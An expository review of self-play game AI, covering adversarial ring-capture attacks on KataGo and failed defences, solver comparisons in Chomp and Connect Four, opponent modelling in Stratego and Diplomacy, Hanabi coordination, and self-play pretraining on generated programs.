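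David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo on AlphaZero's method. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) estimated that it reached about professional strength after a week on some 30 graphics processors. Its network learns faster than AlphaZero's partly because it is trained to make extra predictions, such as which player will own each point of the board at the end. The network also predicts the opponent's next move, so it includes an explicit opponent model. But it learns to do this only from games KataGo plays against itself, and KataGo doesn't use the prediction when choosing its moves.

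### Training an adversary

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023, first released in 2022). Like KataGo, the adversary started from a random network and learned through tree search, but it played its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turns, it took the replies from KataGo's policy. This gave the adversary a model of its actual opponent, but an imperfect one, because the model left out KataGo's search. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters.

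An adversary that starts out playing randomly would learn little from losing every game to a superhuman opponent. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early KataGo network playing without search, then against later networks and deeper searches as it improved.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, playing without search, then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. People would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead, but under the Tromp–Taylor rules they prevented KataGo from scoring the territory around them. The adversary won 99.9% of its games and was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The trick is weak evidence about how well KataGo understands Go, and it failed once KataGo searched 32 steps per move.

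Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and trained a second adversary against it. This adversary used about 14% as much training compute as KataGo and found a much more serious weakness. It won 973 of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, without the passing rule, when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. The researchers judge KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The adversary also won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

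The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It played over 2,300 games on the public server KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. So KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent a cycle like this, because they give each player a single number.

### The ring of stones

The adversary first places a small group of stones where KataGo can surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones gradually form a closed ring, which the adversary then surrounds from outside. With the adversary's stones on both sides, the ring can run out of liberties, the empty points next to its stones. KataGo can usually save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere until it is too late.

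In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group on move 20 and the outer encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring of stones at any time before move 189, with moves that a person with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo's estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often did not fall until one move before the capture.

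According to Wu, the network works out a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, and the network doesn't detect that it has already counted those stones. It therefore counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the closed shape was responsible by changing a stone or two to break the ring, without changing which groups were safe. Many KataGo networks then gave a very different evaluation. The closed shape matters, but the test doesn't confirm that double counting is the reason.

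Deeper search often helps, but not reliably. When the researchers let KataGo search a billion steps in five positions where it had made a mistake after searching a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

KataGo's mistake here is about Go rather than its opponent. The move that saves the ring is correct against anyone, so KataGo could have found it without modeling the adversary or people. An equilibrium strategy would not have this weakness, so KataGo has evidently not reached one.

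### Other engines and unaided people

Without any further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those are low rates, but even the best human players almost never beat these engines. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves.

People can use the weakness more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without computer help against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 search steps per move. Other players have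 since repeated the attack on several engines.

These games make it unlikely that the adversary had only memorised sequences that confuse one network, because Pelrine could understand the plan and adapt it to new opponents. Unlike the engine, Pelrine also had a model of the other player, and knew in advance which mistake the engine would probably make.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began using hand-picked positions with rings from the adversary's games to start about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. By May 2023, the updated network could beat the original adversary in all 400 games at 1,600 search steps. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated networks, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 steps, still by capturing rings.

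In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was training on more ring positions, and they attacked later KataGo networks that had received it. The second was nine rounds of training in which another copy of KataGo learned to beat the current adversary and the adversary then learned to beat KataGo again. The third was a new engine, trained from scratch through self-play, that replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly.

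These are the win rates of the retrained ring-capturing adversaries:

| Defended engine | At 4,096 search steps | At 65,536 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The two KataGo networks faced different adversaries, so the rise between them doesn't mean that the later network was easier to beat. The defences did have some effect. After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier adversary in the series, and a separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. But KataGo's defence against one kind of ring carried over poorly to the next, whereas people find the different kinds about equally easy to handle.

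Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needs no ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating an earlier position prevents it from taking one back. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 search steps, but worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

In August 2026, the KataGo project began generating its self-play games with transformer networks, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than the earlier ones. They report no tests of these networks against ring attacks. The published ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which are unlikely to expose a weakness that all the networks share. The new networks may handle rings better, but the result for Tseng's vision transformer is a good reason not to assume so.

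### Strong play and perfect play in solved games

In Go, nobody knows the best move in most positions, so it is hard to measure how far an engine is from perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) instead uses two games that computers can solve exactly, Connect Four and Chomp.

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it, along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. The solver gives each position s a Grundy number,

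g(s) = the smallest of 0, 1, 2, … that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away

For example, if the next positions are numbered 0, 1 and 3, then g(s) is 2. A player facing a position numbered 0 loses against perfect play, so a winning move leaves the opponent on 0.

Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style agents by self-play and compared 60 complete games per set-up with the solver. Every game contained at least one mistake. In Connect Four, 78.5% of the agents' moves were ones the solver rated best, and their first mistake usually came within the first two moves. In Chomp, they matched the solver on 60.9% of the moves that had a right answer on a 9 × 10 board and 47.4% on a 10 × 11 board.

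On square Chomp boards, by contrast, the agents' sample games were perfect and followed a simple winning strategy exactly. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, a row and a column, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. This strategy fails on a rectangle, where the arms are unequal and the opponent can even them up.

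The agents' errors could also distort their own training. In Connect Four, the player to move still won from 14% of the positions that were lost for it, because the other copy failed to take advantage. Those games train the value estimate on misleading results. Something similar probably happens with rings in Go. If neither copy of KataGo detects that a ring is in danger, the ring survives and the network learns to treat it as safe.

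When Kong and colleagues added the solver's best moves to the training targets, the agents played all 60 games on the 10 × 11 board perfectly. The network could evidently represent a winning line that it had not learned from ordinary self-play. It still missed 6 of 35 winning moves in randomly chosen positions, and none of the Connect Four games was perfect.

The experiments were small, with 7,000 self-play games per Chomp run and 14,000 per Connect Four run, so longer training might remove many of the errors. The Connect Four scoring is also strict, because a move that wins more slowly than the solver's choice counts as a mistake. And since the researchers compared the agents with solvers and not with people, the study doesn't establish that the agents were superhuman. KataGo is better evidence, because serious errors remained after far more training.

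### The human material in KataGo's training

Wu's 2019 paper describes KataGo as learning "without using any pre-existing human-generated data or expert strategic knowledge". This description is less accurate for later versions, and even the early program had more Go-specific help than AlphaZero did.

Some of this help comes from hand-written code that calculates liberty counts and the results of ladders, which KataGo's network receives as inputs, according to Wang and colleagues. The ladder code solved a problem that self-play had handled badly in ELF OpenGo. But the liberty counts did not prevent the mistakes with rings.

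The release notes for KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describe networks that also had help from human play. In roughly 5–10% of their training, human and other external data supplied the starting positions or moves to search more deeply. KataGo's search still chose the moves, so the networks didn't learn to imitate people. One aim was to improve KataGo's play in the "flying dagger", an extremely complicated corner opening. The developers thought these networks might be slightly weaker against other KataGo networks, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely come up in those games.

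In one run, Wu's team started about 70% of the self-play games from positions in Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a classic Go problem, many of them taken from earlier human solutions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* gives one reason for this choice: Go engines were already known to have blind spots for unusual shapes and to misread very large fights.

The project also offers a network trained to predict the moves of human players of different ranks and periods. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists it separately from the main run, so its existence doesn't mean that the main engine models people.

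It isn't clear how much human material went into the network that Wang and colleagues first attacked. They say that KataGo had trained on a large collection of flying dagger variations, so it probably wasn't trained entirely without human data. Positions from human play had evidently not removed the weakness, though few of them would have contained rings.

### Would human games have closed the gap?

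The lack of human games may not explain the weakness. People play in ways that KataGo doesn't, so learning from their games might have exposed its mistake. But people rarely form large rings either, so a network trained on their games might generalise just as badly.

The most useful evidence comes from networks that learned only from people. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on the same million games between strong players on the Tygem server. One network was fully convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks among its ten blocks. The researchers then played both networks against Wang's adversary from 24 positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

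The convolutional network was trained without self-play, so self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. Human games didn't reliably teach the network to read ladders. A probe trained to predict whether a ladder would work was right 59% of the time on the convolutional network and 80% on the mixed one. Network structure therefore had a large effect even when the human data stayed the same.

The games began with rings in place, so they don't show how often a human-trained network would let one form. Ju and colleagues also did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and the network's advantage might not have survived if they had. Tseng's vision transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 search steps, but 78% to a retrained one even at 65,536 steps.

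Tseng and colleagues concluded that the weakness came either from AlphaZero-style training or from deep learning more generally. Ju's results favour the broader explanation. The history of KataGo's repairs does too, because the network was trained on far more rings than ordinary human games would probably contain and still failed on new ones.

Self-play probably still contributed, because a copy of KataGo that shares the mistake can't exploit it, whereas a different opponent might. That opponent didn't have to be human, since the program that exposed the weakness was trained without human games.

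Researchers have not yet run the experiment that would settle whether starting with human games changes how vulnerable an engine is. They would need to train two engines to equal strength, identical except that one began with human games, and then use the same computing power to train a new adversary against each. FineArt and Golaxy, two other engines vulnerable to ring attacks, can't replace this experiment because they are closed-source, so it is hard to tell what they learned from.

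An amateur can save a ring of stones by applying the ordinary rule that a group with too few liberties is in danger, whatever its shape, so people's resistance to the attack doesn't seem to depend on having seen many rings. Records of human games contain the moves people chose but not the rules they used to choose them. Wu solved KataGo's ladder problem by writing code that reads ladders, but this kind of fix works only for weaknesses someone has already found.

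## Stratego and Diplomacy: opponent models in games beyond chess and Go

KataGo could have saved its rings without knowing anything about its opponent, but in some other games it is harder to ignore who the opponent is. In Stratego, players can't see the types of each other's pieces and have to infer them largely from how the opponent moves. In Diplomacy, a player has to guess what six others intend and usually needs some of them to cooperate.

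### Bluffing without a theory of mind

Each of the two players in Stratego starts by secretly arranging 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board. They take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal those two pieces and the weaker one leaves the board. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the Spy defeats it by attacking first. Bombs and the Flag can't move, and a player wins by capturing the other's Flag.

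Predictable players give their pieces away, so good play involves bluffing. To take an invented example, a player advances an unknown piece towards an enemy 8. It is either the 10 or a Scout, one of the weakest pieces. If the 8 retreats, the player gains 1 point. If it stands its ground, the player gains 2 with the 10 and loses 2 with the Scout. When a share b of these advances are bluffs, standing its ground costs the opponent an average of

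2(1 − b) − 2b = 2 − 4b

This equals the loss from retreating when b is ¼. A player who bluffs at that rate cannot be exploited, and the calculation uses only the game's payoffs. A player who knew that an opponent was timid could win more by bluffing more often.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned to bluff entirely through self-play. Its network maps what one player can see directly to a probability for each move, without searching ahead or explicitly estimating the opponent's hidden pieces.

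Ordinary self-play tends to go round in circles in games like this. If one copy bluffs too often, the other learns to stand its ground, so the first stops bluffing, the second starts to retreat again, and bluffing pays once more. To prevent this, DeepNash's designers changed the reward:

r′ = r − η log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + η log(π(b)/π₀(b))

Here r is the ordinary reward, a is the player's move and b is the opponent's. Each π is the current probability of a move, π₀ is its probability under a fixed reference strategy, and η sets the size of the penalty. If η is 0.2 and a player makes a move with probability 0.5 when its reference probability is 0.1, the player loses 0.2 × log 5, or about 0.32, and the opponent gains the same amount. The penalty damps the swings until both strategies settle. The settled strategies then become the new reference, and the process repeats. This provably leads to an equilibrium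 in small games, but nobody can compute how close DeepNash came to one in Stratego.

DeepNash bluffed in some of its games. In one, it chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, as a player might with the 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to catch the supposed 10 and lost it to the Scout. In another, the opponent apparently took DeepNash's real 10 for a weaker piece, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. DeepNash's evaluations also took information into account. In one position it had lost a 7 and an 8, but many of the opponent's best pieces had been revealed while its own were still hidden. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

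Perolat and colleagues say that they use words like "deception" for convenience, which seems right. DeepNash only had to learn that advancing an unrevealed piece improves its chances of winning in certain positions. It may have had no representation of what the other player believed, and a few selected games aren't enough to determine whether it did.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and placed third in its rankings. These results probably overstate its strength. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most players had left Gravon by then. Those who remained didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost most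 of its games against the highest-ranked players it faced.

### Ataraxos and its belief network

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. It learned from 163 million games against itself, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, and its training cost less than $8,000. One network arranges the pieces, and another chooses moves and estimates the result. As with DeepNash, a penalty kept the learning stable, here by pulling play towards randomness. The researchers started with large updates and a strong penalty, then reduced both.

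The researchers then trained another network, the belief network, to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. They trained it on games that the finished version of Ataraxos played against itself, so they had the correct answers for every position. The network receives what one player knows and predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, taking into account those it has already predicted.

Such an estimate has to include an opponent model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an arrangement h, given the opponent's observed moves m, is

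P(h | m) ∝ P(h) × P(m | h)

The first term on the right depends on how the opponent arranges pieces, and the second on how the opponent moves them. Ataraxos's belief network learned both from the way Ataraxos itself arranges and moves pieces.

The estimate can therefore be wrong about a person. Suppose an unknown piece is equally likely to be a 10 or a Scout, and Ataraxos would advance a 10 in 90% of such positions and a Scout in 30%. If the piece advances, the probability that it is the 10 rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. For a person who would advance the 10 just as often but the Scout 60% of the time, the correct figure is 60%. A network trained on Ataraxos's own games cannot learn how often people advance Scouts.

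Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the belief network. It tries its candidate moves in these positions and plays each one out for up to 40 moves, using its own move network for both sides. It then modestly raises the probabilities of the moves that did best and samples a move from the new probabilities. Ataraxos therefore models the opponent as a copy of itself, both when it guesses what the opponent's pieces are and when it predicts how they will move.

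### Why the wrong opponent model was good enough

The Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer played the games over three weeks and received a bonus for every win or draw. He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep using it. According to *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, the former world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program.

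One reason for the success is that Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game, so a strategy close to equilibrium is hard for anyone to exploit. The belief network and search only adjust a strategy that is already strong. Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part contributes:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, without search | 2,095 |
| Full search with the belief network | 2,218 |
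| Search with beliefs that assume random play | 2,148 |
| Full search, free to depart from the move network | 1,733 |

In the third version, the program assumed that the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random. This is a poor model of a serious player, but the rules still let the program infer what some pieces are. A piece that has moved can't be a Bomb, for example, and one that crosses several squares in a single move must be a Scout. Search with these beliefs still gained 53 points over the move network, compared with 123 for the full version. The confidence intervals for the two searches overlap slightly, so it is uncertain exactly how much the belief network adds.

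The last row shows the results without the penalty that normally keeps the search close to the move network's choices. The program played much worse than it did with no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had exploited quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. Ataraxos could use a model of itself against a person partly because the penalty limited the model's influence.

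The researchers also trained the belief network with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one clue. They did this because people reach positions that Ataraxos would not reach against itself. Dropout may make the network's estimates more robust, but it adds no information about people.

The ratings in the table almost certainly come from games between programs. The closest thing to a test on a person is two 50-game series of Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side. The move network alone beat Niemeijer with 26 wins, 3 draws and 21 losses. The full program then beat him with 31 wins, 5 draws and 14 losses, although by then he knew its style. The score rose from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the beliefs and search helped against him too, but with so few games the difference could easily be chance. The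 first series does show that the program didn't need a belief network to beat him at Barrage.

Players noticed that Ataraxos uses some common bluffs sparingly and tries others that people consider far too risky. They described some of its gambles as arrogant, "in the sense of not respecting the opponent". People presumably judge a bluff by how other people respond to it, whereas Ataraxos learned from how copies of itself responded.

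The belief network thus models opponents, but not humans in particular. Twenty games can't rule out a serious weakness, since Niemeijer had far fewer chances to find one than the program that learned to beat KataGo. But the match is good evidence that an engine can infer a person's hidden pieces without having learned how people hide them.

### DORA and two-player Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe before the First World War. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. Each turn, all players write orders for their units at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. Since units of equal strength block each other, attacks usually need support. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their orders.

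Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, far too many to examine. DORA's policy network therefore proposes a short list for each player, and the program looks for an equilibrium among those. It plays through the turn repeatedly in simulation and tracks the regret R(a) of each set of orders a, meaning how much more it would have earned than the player's actual mixture of choices. The next probability of choosing a is

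σ(a) = max(0, R(a)) / Σ max(0, R(b))

where the sum runs over every option b on the list. If three options have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities become 75%, 25% and 0. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of these choices approaches an equilibrium. DORA also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds a changed set to the list if it does better. The policy network then learns to propose the orders used in the equilibrium, and a value network learns the expected result.

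DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In 26 games against five leading players, including the one ranked first, it scored 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choices. But an agent that the researchers trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of the time, so DORA, like KataGo, had evidently not reached an equilibrium.

### One stranger among six

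In seven-player Diplomacy, an agent's results depended on the other players. Bakhtin and colleagues played one agent against six copies of another. A winner scores 100%, and in a draw each player's share is proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. Equally good players would average one-seventh, or 14.3%.

The researchers used three agents based on human data. DipNet imitates human players. SearchBot looks one turn ahead with networks trained on human games. HumanDNVI-NPU started with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play, while a network that imitates people kept proposing the moves. They also trained a second DORA from a different random start.

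| Other agent | One DORA among six of them | One of them among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Second DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |

A lone DORA did slightly worse than average against SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot lost badly against DORAs. A lone DORA beat the average against DipNets, but a lone SearchBot scored 49.4% against them.

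The agents seem to have learned incompatible ways of playing. Differences in strength can't fully explain the last two rows, though the first two alone could mean that DORA was stronger and that a lone agent is always at some disadvantage against six copies of another. HumanDNVI-NPU and DORA each did terribly among copies of the other, whereas a stronger agent should have done reasonably well as the outsider. Even the two DORAs, which differed only in their random start, couldn't play well with each other.

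### Why there can be many equilibria

Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the existence of many equilibria. In Diplomacy, a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Suppose two allies can attack a third player in the north or the south, and gain a point each if their orders match:

| | Ally supports the north | Ally supports the south |
|---|---|---|
| Player attacks in the north | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
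| Player attacks in the south | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

"Both north" and "both south" are both equilibria, since neither ally gains by changing alone. Self-play can settle on either. But if one player has learned "north" and their ally has learned "south", both get nothing, even though each is following an equilibrium strategy.

This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy guarantees its result against every opponent. If two copies of Ataraxos settled on different equilibria, neither would do worse as a result. In Diplomacy, mismatches could multiply. With ten independent choices like the one above, two separately trained agents would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all of them.

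Games with more than two players pose a second problem. An equilibrium protects against one player changing strategy while the rest stay the same. When DORA plays against six people, all six behave differently from its training partners, so it has no such protection, even though the seven scores still add up to a fixed total.

Human conventions matter because an agent can't tell from the rules alone which solutions people have settled on. It could solve the game perfectly and still choose "north" in a community that plays "south". It can learn the convention from records of human games.

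Self-play can also make an agent lose the conventions it learned from human games if the later training doesn't reward keeping them. HumanDNVI-NPU, which starts from human games and keeps its move-proposal network fixed during self-play, scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4% after 300,000. When self-play also updated the move-proposal network, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%.

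### DORA and its successor among people

Bakhtin and colleagues later tested this with people by entering a retrained DORA in a tournament where each game had one agent and six human players. None of the players knew which of the others was the agent. DORA's average score over 50 games was 13%, close to an equal share among seven players, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

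Three experts then reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent had played them. One thought DORA seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do". When it played Turkey, for example, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. This expert thought DORA didn't allow for vindictiveness, which sometimes leads people to retaliate even when another move would serve them better. Another noticed that DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it.

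These are failures to predict people, much as we would expect from the multiple-equilibria argument. But the experts also criticised DORA's openings and defence, and one said it blundered even when working alone. Some of its poor score may therefore come from weak play rather than missing conventions.

The same researchers' new agent, Diplodocus, kept a human model throughout its training. Each simulated player tried to maximise

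expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's policy, τ is a policy that imitates people, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A large λ keeps a player close to human habits, and a small one lets it pursue the best score. During training, the simulated players used a mixture of values. In real games, Diplodocus assumed that the others might have any of several values, while it played with a small one itself.

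Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% in the tournament, about twice DORA's score, and ranked first and third. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is fairly clear. Another agent, trained to do as well as possible against a human-imitating policy, averaged 23% and ranked sixth. Bakhtin and colleagues think this approach suffers because the imitation makes more bad mistakes than people do, and an agent can learn to rely on those mistakes. Leela's odds networks also learned from human-imitating opponents, but success in odds games depends on how people go wrong, while success in Diplomacy also depends on how they cooperate.

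Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, gives a similar result. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that a self-play agent averaged 23.99 with itself but only 9.15 with human partners.

### Which games require a human model

The number of players matters less than whether they share interests. The problem arises with only two players in Hanabi, where their interests coincide completely. Self-play has produced superhuman play in six-player poker, even though the two-player guarantee doesn't apply there. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to how adversarial poker is. A poker player rarely needs help from anyone else at the table, so there are few conventions to get wrong.

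Extra players matter mainly because they make alliances possible. Two players can gain at the expense of a third, even if only one can eventually win. Diplomacy's rules make such alliances almost essential.

| Game | Players | Shared interests | Self-play engine with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | 2 | None | Beat the champion |
| France against Austria | 2 | None | Beat leading players |
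| Six-player poker | 6 | Few | Superhuman |
| Seven-player Diplomacy | 7 | Temporary alliances | About an equal share of the score |
| Hanabi | 2 | Complete | Poor partner |

An engine doesn't need a model of humans in a cooperative game as long as it never has to cooperate with one. Sokota and colleagues used Ataraxos's methods for *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, and beat the best earlier programs. They also set new records in Hanabi. In both games, the cooperating players were copies of the same program, so their conventions always matched.

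Better training can reduce the need for human data even when an agent has human partners. In Hanabi, an agent might learn that a hint about blue cards means "play your first card". *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives this as an example of a convention that works in self-play but that other partners don't understand. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, discourages such conventions by randomly relabelling the colours between training partners, so that they can't rely on a special meaning for "blue". Without learning from any human games, their agent averaged 15.75 points with human partners, compared with 9.15 for the ordinary self-play agent.

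Other-Play can only remove conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, such as the names of colours. It can't identify which of two plans people prefer when the plans differ in more than their labels. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, such methods have had some success in simplified settings, but nobody has shown that they can compete with people in large games that require cooperation.

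## Self-play beyond board games: training from scratch on programs and open-ended tasks

The engines described so far all learned from games with exact rules and a definite result, but most tasks people want AI to do have neither. Training a system from scratch on open-ended tasks requires something else for it to practise on and another way to tell whether it is improving.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks using computer programs. One network, the generator, writes short programs, and the other, the learner, tries to predict what they print. Both start from random parameters, and neither trains on text, images or any other record of the world. The researchers then tested the learner on real data, including web pages and classical melodies.

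### How the two networks train

The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Its memory is a strip of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Its eight instructions move left or right along the strip, add or subtract 1, open or close a loop, read in a random number, and print the current cell's number.

One of the generator's programs was `+[.++]`. The first plus sign raises the cell from 0 to 1. The instructions in brackets then print the number and add 2, repeating for as long as the cell isn't 0. The output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The learner sees only this output and predicts each number from the ones before it.

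Any string of instructions is a valid program, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets, wraps around at the end of its memory and stops after a fixed number of steps. The learner can therefore study even the gibberish that the generator writes at the start. In an ordinary programming language, nearly all of that gibberish would crash.

In each round, the machine runs a batch of new programs, some old ones, and slightly altered copies of successful ones. The learner takes one training step on the outputs, and the generator shifts towards the programs that earned the most reward. A penalty keeps the generator fairly close to its starting behaviour of picking instructions at random, which favours short programs.

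Cowsik and colleagues call this self-play, although the generator doesn't compete with the learner. The generator is rewarded for giving the learner something useful to learn, whereas a Go engine is rewarded for beating a copy of itself.

### Choosing what to reward

The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner predicted badly. The trouble is that random numbers are the hardest of all to predict and teach nothing. They settled on a reward that compares what a program would teach with what the learner has recently managed to learn:

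r = |Σ gᵢ pᵢ dᵢ|

The sum runs over the learner's parameters. The gradient gᵢ measures how fast the learner's error on the program's output rises as parameter i increases. The term dᵢ is that parameter's value halfway through the training so far minus its current value, so at round 1,000 the earlier value comes from round 500. The factor pᵢ adjusts for how large a step the training procedure takes in each parameter.

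Suppose the learner has two parameters, both factors pᵢ are 1, and d is (3, 0), so recent learning changed only the first parameter. A program with the gradient (2, 1) gets a reward of 6. A program with the gradient (0, 5) gets no reward, even though the learner predicts it badly, because its gradient involves only the second parameter, which recent learning did not change. A program the learner has already mastered has a gradient near zero, so it also gets little reward. The reward therefore favours material slightly beyond what the learner can do.

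In AlphaZero's training, the rules of the game determined the result. The researchers chose this formula after trying several others on small models, and nothing about the Turing machine requires it.

### Predicting data that neither network had seen

Computers store text, images and sound as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, like the program outputs, so the learner can predict them in the same way. Its error is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the byte that came next. Guessing evenly among all 256 values gives an error of 8 bits per byte. The table gives the errors for groups of four learners with a million parameters each, whose predictions the researchers averaged. The last column is for learners that trained on randomly chosen programs in the same language.

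| Data | Error after self-play | Error after random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Formal mathematical proofs | 3.38 | 7.39 |
| Classical melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Recorded sound, 8-bit | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The choice of programs made a large difference, and so did the choice of reward. When Cowsik and colleagues rewarded each program by how much the learner's error fell after a training step, the error on web text was 7.40, although some of those runs broke down completely. When they reversed the sign of the reward, the error was 10.62, worse than giving every option equal probability.

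The generator also seems to have improved during training. The researchers trained new learners on fixed collections of programs from different periods of the generator's training. Given the same amount of training, learners predicted text, images and sound better when their collections included programs from later periods.

Larger learners with more training did better still, though the largest had only about 24 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The researchers fitted the error L to the computing power C spent on self-play:

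L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the floor that the error approaches, and α sets how quickly it approaches. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times the computing power removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor. Published values of α for models that learn directly from text range from 0.048 to 0.099.

A similar α means a similar rate of progress towards the floor, but the floor can be much higher for a learner that has never seen English, so this result does not show that self-play is as good as reading. The values are also rather unstable. The reported α for the photographs was 0.145, but only 0.066 when the same pictures were stored with the bytes in a different order.

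Cowsik and colleagues explain the improvement by separating two things that a model can learn from data. Universal structure, such as copying, nesting and recursion, turns up in data of many kinds. Contingent information, such as English spelling, belongs to one particular source. They write the error as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D_c^b + K/D_u^g

where N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information it has received, D_u is the amount of universal structure, and the other letters are constants. Self-play adds only to D_u. The last term can therefore keep shrinking while the one for contingent information stays where it is. They suggest, cautiously, that universal structure may account for an important part of what ordinary models gain from more data. The formula fits the results, but the researchers assumed the division and measured neither quantity directly.

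Self-play still helps when the learner later trains on real data. On the photographs, a network that started from self-play needed 421 million bytes of training to converge, compared with 588 million for one that started from random parameters. Their final errors differed only slightly. These figures exclude the self-play itself, for which the researchers allowed up to 34 billion bytes, so the self-play network would have to be reused many times to reduce the total amount of training.

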